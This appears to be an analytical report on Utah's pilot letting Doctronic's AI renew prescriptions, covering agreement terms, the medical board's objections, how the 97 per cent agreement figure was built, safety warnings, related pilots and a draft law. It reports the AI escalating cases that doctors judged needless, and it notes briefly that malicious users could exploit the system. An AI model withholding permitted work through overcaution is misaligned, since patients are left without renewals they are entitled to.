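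The Office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so the pilot may have later adopted a separate count for each drug class. Counting separately matters because 250 cases with no serious errors are still consistent with a serious error rate of up to 1.2 per cent. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so separate counts would mean 2,250 patients in phase one and 9,000 in phase two. Even separate counts would not distinguish every important risk, because flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, is in the same class as ordinary blood-pressure tablets.

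The agreement names several benchmarks but sets no pass mark for any of them. In phase one, Doctronic must report how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. Under the agreement's text alone, a product would move to phase two after its 250th patient even if doctors agreed with it in only 60 per cent of cases.

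In April 2026, officials added the condition that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. They can enforce this because the agreement lets the Office impose further safeguards. But the condition sets no numerical threshold, so Doctronic cannot know what result would be enough, and the public cannot tell whether officials have lowered their standard.

The review rate in phase two is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would mean about 100 reviews, whereas the agreement requires all 1,000.

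### The medical board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office on 20 April. Eleven of its 14 members, eight doctors and three physician assistants, signed the letter. They had learned of the pilot only after it was running. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that without this review patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

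Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the Office had adopted many of their suggestions. The response described the board's role as advisory and added in a footnote that such letters may come only from public meetings.

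The officials' argument is sound for phase one if the doctors review renewals carefully. It does not answer the board's objection to later phases, when a doctor would review a renewal after the patient had received it, or not at all. The board also had a good procedural complaint, because it is responsible for protecting patients and a few weeks' consultation before launch would have been a small burden.

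The Office has since formed a joint working group with the board, and under its current process board members may serve as outside reviewers. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of State of Utah slides about a state work group that advises the board, lists what is still missing, including a framework for judging competence and scope, a standard way to report near misses, and a clear line between a pilot and ordinary use.

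### The memorandum of 6 May

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tightening it. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) first considers whether to require Doctronic to view a patient's electronic health record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy supplied a drug, but a full record might also show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital stopped the drug last week.

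The Office considered three options. It could require access to the patient's record or, failing that, a free video appointment. It could require Doctronic to offer both and note why a patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. It recommended the second option because the first would exclude people without a regular doctor, whom the pilot is partly meant to help. By one estimate, 22 per cent of Utah's adults have no regular doctor.

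Part of the reasoning is weak. The memorandum argues that records matter less here because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later, it calls for current laboratory results before the AI renews three drugs on the list (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) and a blood test for patients taking a fourth, chlorthalidone.

The proposed drug rules are much better:

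- Doctronic would remove flecainide, and other drugs for irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- Before renewing the three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, the AI would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, recent painkillers and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor.
- Patients on those drugs would see a doctor at about day 90, and a doctor would review them twice a year after that.
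- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

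It is unclear how much of this took effect. Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 drugs, one fewer than in the agreement, which may reflect flecainide's removal. But a late-August *JAMA Internal Medicine* article still described terms that capped damages and denied any doctor–patient relationship.

### What the 97 per cent measures

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The table shows outcomes per 100 cases, converted from the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

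| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor wanted more information; the second sided with the AI | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor thought the information was sufficient | 2 |
| Escalated the case | The doctor agreed that it needed a human | 19 |
| Escalated the case | The doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

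Doctronic's widely quoted figure of 97 per cent agreement covers the 72 cases in which the AI recommended renewal. The first doctor agreed with the AI in 91 per cent of them. The 97 per cent figure also counts cases in which the first doctor disagreed but a second doctor sided with the AI.

This method could only raise the score, because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected. If she had read the other 66, she might have objected to some of those. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a doctor could approve a renewal without learning of a kidney problem that the patient hadn't mentioned and that wasn't in the Surescripts data.

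The nine overcautious escalations are less worrying, because a new product should send doubtful cases to a doctor. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome". But one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would change the system's most important safety feature, so the earlier results would be a poor guide to how the tuned version escalates.

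### 2,317 requests and 13 warnings

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. In the May results, the AI had recommended renewal for 72 per cent. The May figure probably covers only requests that reached a clinical decision, which would exclude people who gave up or asked for a drug not on the list.

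In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Nonalgorithmic does not give the total number reviewed, but in the first five months both doctors objected to about 3 per cent of the AI's recommendations. At that rate, 13 cases would imply about 430 reviewed renewals, which is consistent with the fewer than 600 renewals completed. If doctors had reviewed all 2,317 requests, the rate would be 0.6 per cent, but 2 or 3 per cent seems more likely.

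That is too high for a product about to work alone, unless nearly all of the concerns were minor, which they may have been. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months after launch, reports that no disagreement so far had rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but it has to tell the state only about those "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate may never connect the decline with a renewed prescription or report it to Doctronic.

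Outside checks are starting late. A third party found that malicious users could exploit the system, though the Office thinks its safeguards protect typical users. Ten volunteer clinicians have been reviewing Doctronic's results for the state. They could do the most good by starting with the 13 warnings and a random sample of the renewals that the first doctor approved.

### What the AI cannot see

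The strongest criticism is that the system may lack relevant medical information. In their August *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues note that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The AI asks patients about their tests, but a patient may truthfully answer that she had a kidney test last month without knowing that the result was bad.

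Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, made a similar point to the Associated Press, speaking for himself. He said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history has changed.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, wrote to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to work independently. This is right, especially when the doctor and the AI have the same incomplete information.

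Responsibility for errors is another problem. If a doctor renews the wrong drug, a patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. Under Doctronic's system, the blame could fall on the company, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms. Jaiswal and colleagues report that those terms also require individual arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet worked out how to decide such claims. She also thinks most drugs on the list are low risk, which makes the pilot more defensible than one that began with blood thinners alone.

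### The case from missed medication

Going without a renewal also harms patients. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost. If both figures were right, that difficulty would account for about 37,500 deaths a year. Utah has roughly 1 per cent of the country's people, so its share would be about 375.

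That calculation probably overstates what Doctronic could prevent. The estimate links missed medicine to deaths without showing that another renewal would have prevented each one, and a $4 service doesn't lower the price of the drug. Still, if Doctronic prevented even a tenth of those deaths, it would save dozens of lives a year.

Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. The AI is available at night, works in several languages and takes minutes.

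The memorandum also argues that critics compare the pilot with an ideal that ordinary care often fails to meet. Doctors commonly approve refills from a queue without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Utah lets pharmacists refill a non-controlled drug already on file in an emergency without a doctor's authorisation, for up to 30 days or the amount last supplied.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks doctors carefully reconsider every renewal now. But an emergency refill covers only a short gap, and the pharmacist may know the patient. Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term illness, where the memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most.

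So far, the pilot has produced little evidence of benefit. The Office postponed most measures of benefit to later phases, and fewer than 600 renewals would not be enough to detect a change in deaths or hospital visits. A better early measure would be the number of days patients go without their medicine. The Office could compare people who use Doctronic with similar people who ask their usual clinic for a refill.

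### Legion, Nolla and the October pilots

Utah's second agreement, with Legion Health, corrects one of the main faults in the first. Legion's AI renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

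Doctronic would have failed this test with either of its published figures, 91 or 97 per cent. Legion's thresholds may be too strict if competent doctors disagree with each other more often than the thresholds allow. The Office now expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree among themselves, which would let it set a threshold that a good product could meet.

In October Utah approved three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one for initial acne prescriptions, one for refills, and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans. All three could eventually work without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

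| Pilot | What the AI does | Latest known phase |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews listed drugs | Phase one, seven months after launch |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs | Approved by June; the state's summary gives no current phase |
| Nolla Health | Issues first prescriptions for acne | Approved in October, so at most in the first of three stages of physician review |
| August | Apparently the refill pilot | Approved in October, so probably in its first phase or not yet open |
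| Pelvic floor pilot | Produces care plans | Approved in October, so probably in its first phase or not yet open |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne pilot will cost from $4.99 a month. The pilot is the largest step because Nolla's AI has to assess patients whose problem no clinician has diagnosed. Gillian Leng would keep British physician associates from seeing most such patients. Acne is seldom dangerous, so it is a sensible condition to start with, but Doctronic's record with renewals provides almost no evidence that Nolla's product will diagnose well.

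Utah's agreement with Nolla's owner, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), starts its 12-month period when the product reaches customers. Doctronic's period started when its agreement was signed, more than two months before the public announcement. Nolla's version is a small improvement, because a pilot produces no evidence until people can use the product.

Utah has also signed contracts with outside organisations, including University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* mentions new partnerships with third-party evaluators.

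On 24 November the Office published draft language for a permanent law that would sort clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a clinician reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

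Doctronic's phase one appears to fit the first class and phase two the second. Phase three would probably fall into the third, since nobody would ever review most renewals. A review would count as meaningful only if a clinician evaluated the specific output for that patient before the patient received it, so signing a batch unread would not qualify. The Office calls the draft "not set in stone".

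### Grading the pilot

Utah earns a C for its choice of who holds the permission. Doctronic holds it, cannot transfer it without written consent, and is responsible for monitoring the product. But the agreement does not require a new test when the underlying model changes, even though Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. The version that eventually works alone could differ greatly from the one that doctors checked in January. According to TechTarget, Mello warns in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary that vendors may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original approval received.

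The pilot's scope deserves a B. Limiting it to a closed list of renewals is a cautious way to begin. The May proposals would raise the grade by adding patient screening and required test results for some of the riskier drugs. Utah should have set those conditions before launch, because flecainide was just as dangerous in January.

The steps of supervision also earn a B. They come in a sensible order, and officials kept Doctronic in phase one for at least seven months. But the last step has doctors review too few renewals for such a small service. The AI completed at most 67 renewals a month on average, so doctors checking a 5 to 10 per cent sample would see three to seven a month. If they would object to one renewal in 50, they would find such a case only about once every 8 to 15 months. Until the service grows, its doctors could keep reading every renewal.

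The evidence gets a D because Doctronic began with no pass mark and a study of a different task, and its own doctors then supplied the main results. Legion's thresholds and the new outside evaluators show that the Office is learning. Before phase two begins, the Office should set a written pass mark for Doctronic based on serious errors as well as agreement.

Utah earns a C for withdrawal. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is more power than most regulators have over a doctor. But the agreement doesn't set a number of errors that would trigger a suspension, or describe how the service could resume after one. The medical board can only advise. Stopping the service would at least be easy now, because few patients depend on it and most of those who do could get an emergency refill from their pharmacist while they found a doctor. Utah should set suspension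 triggers while stopping is still easy.
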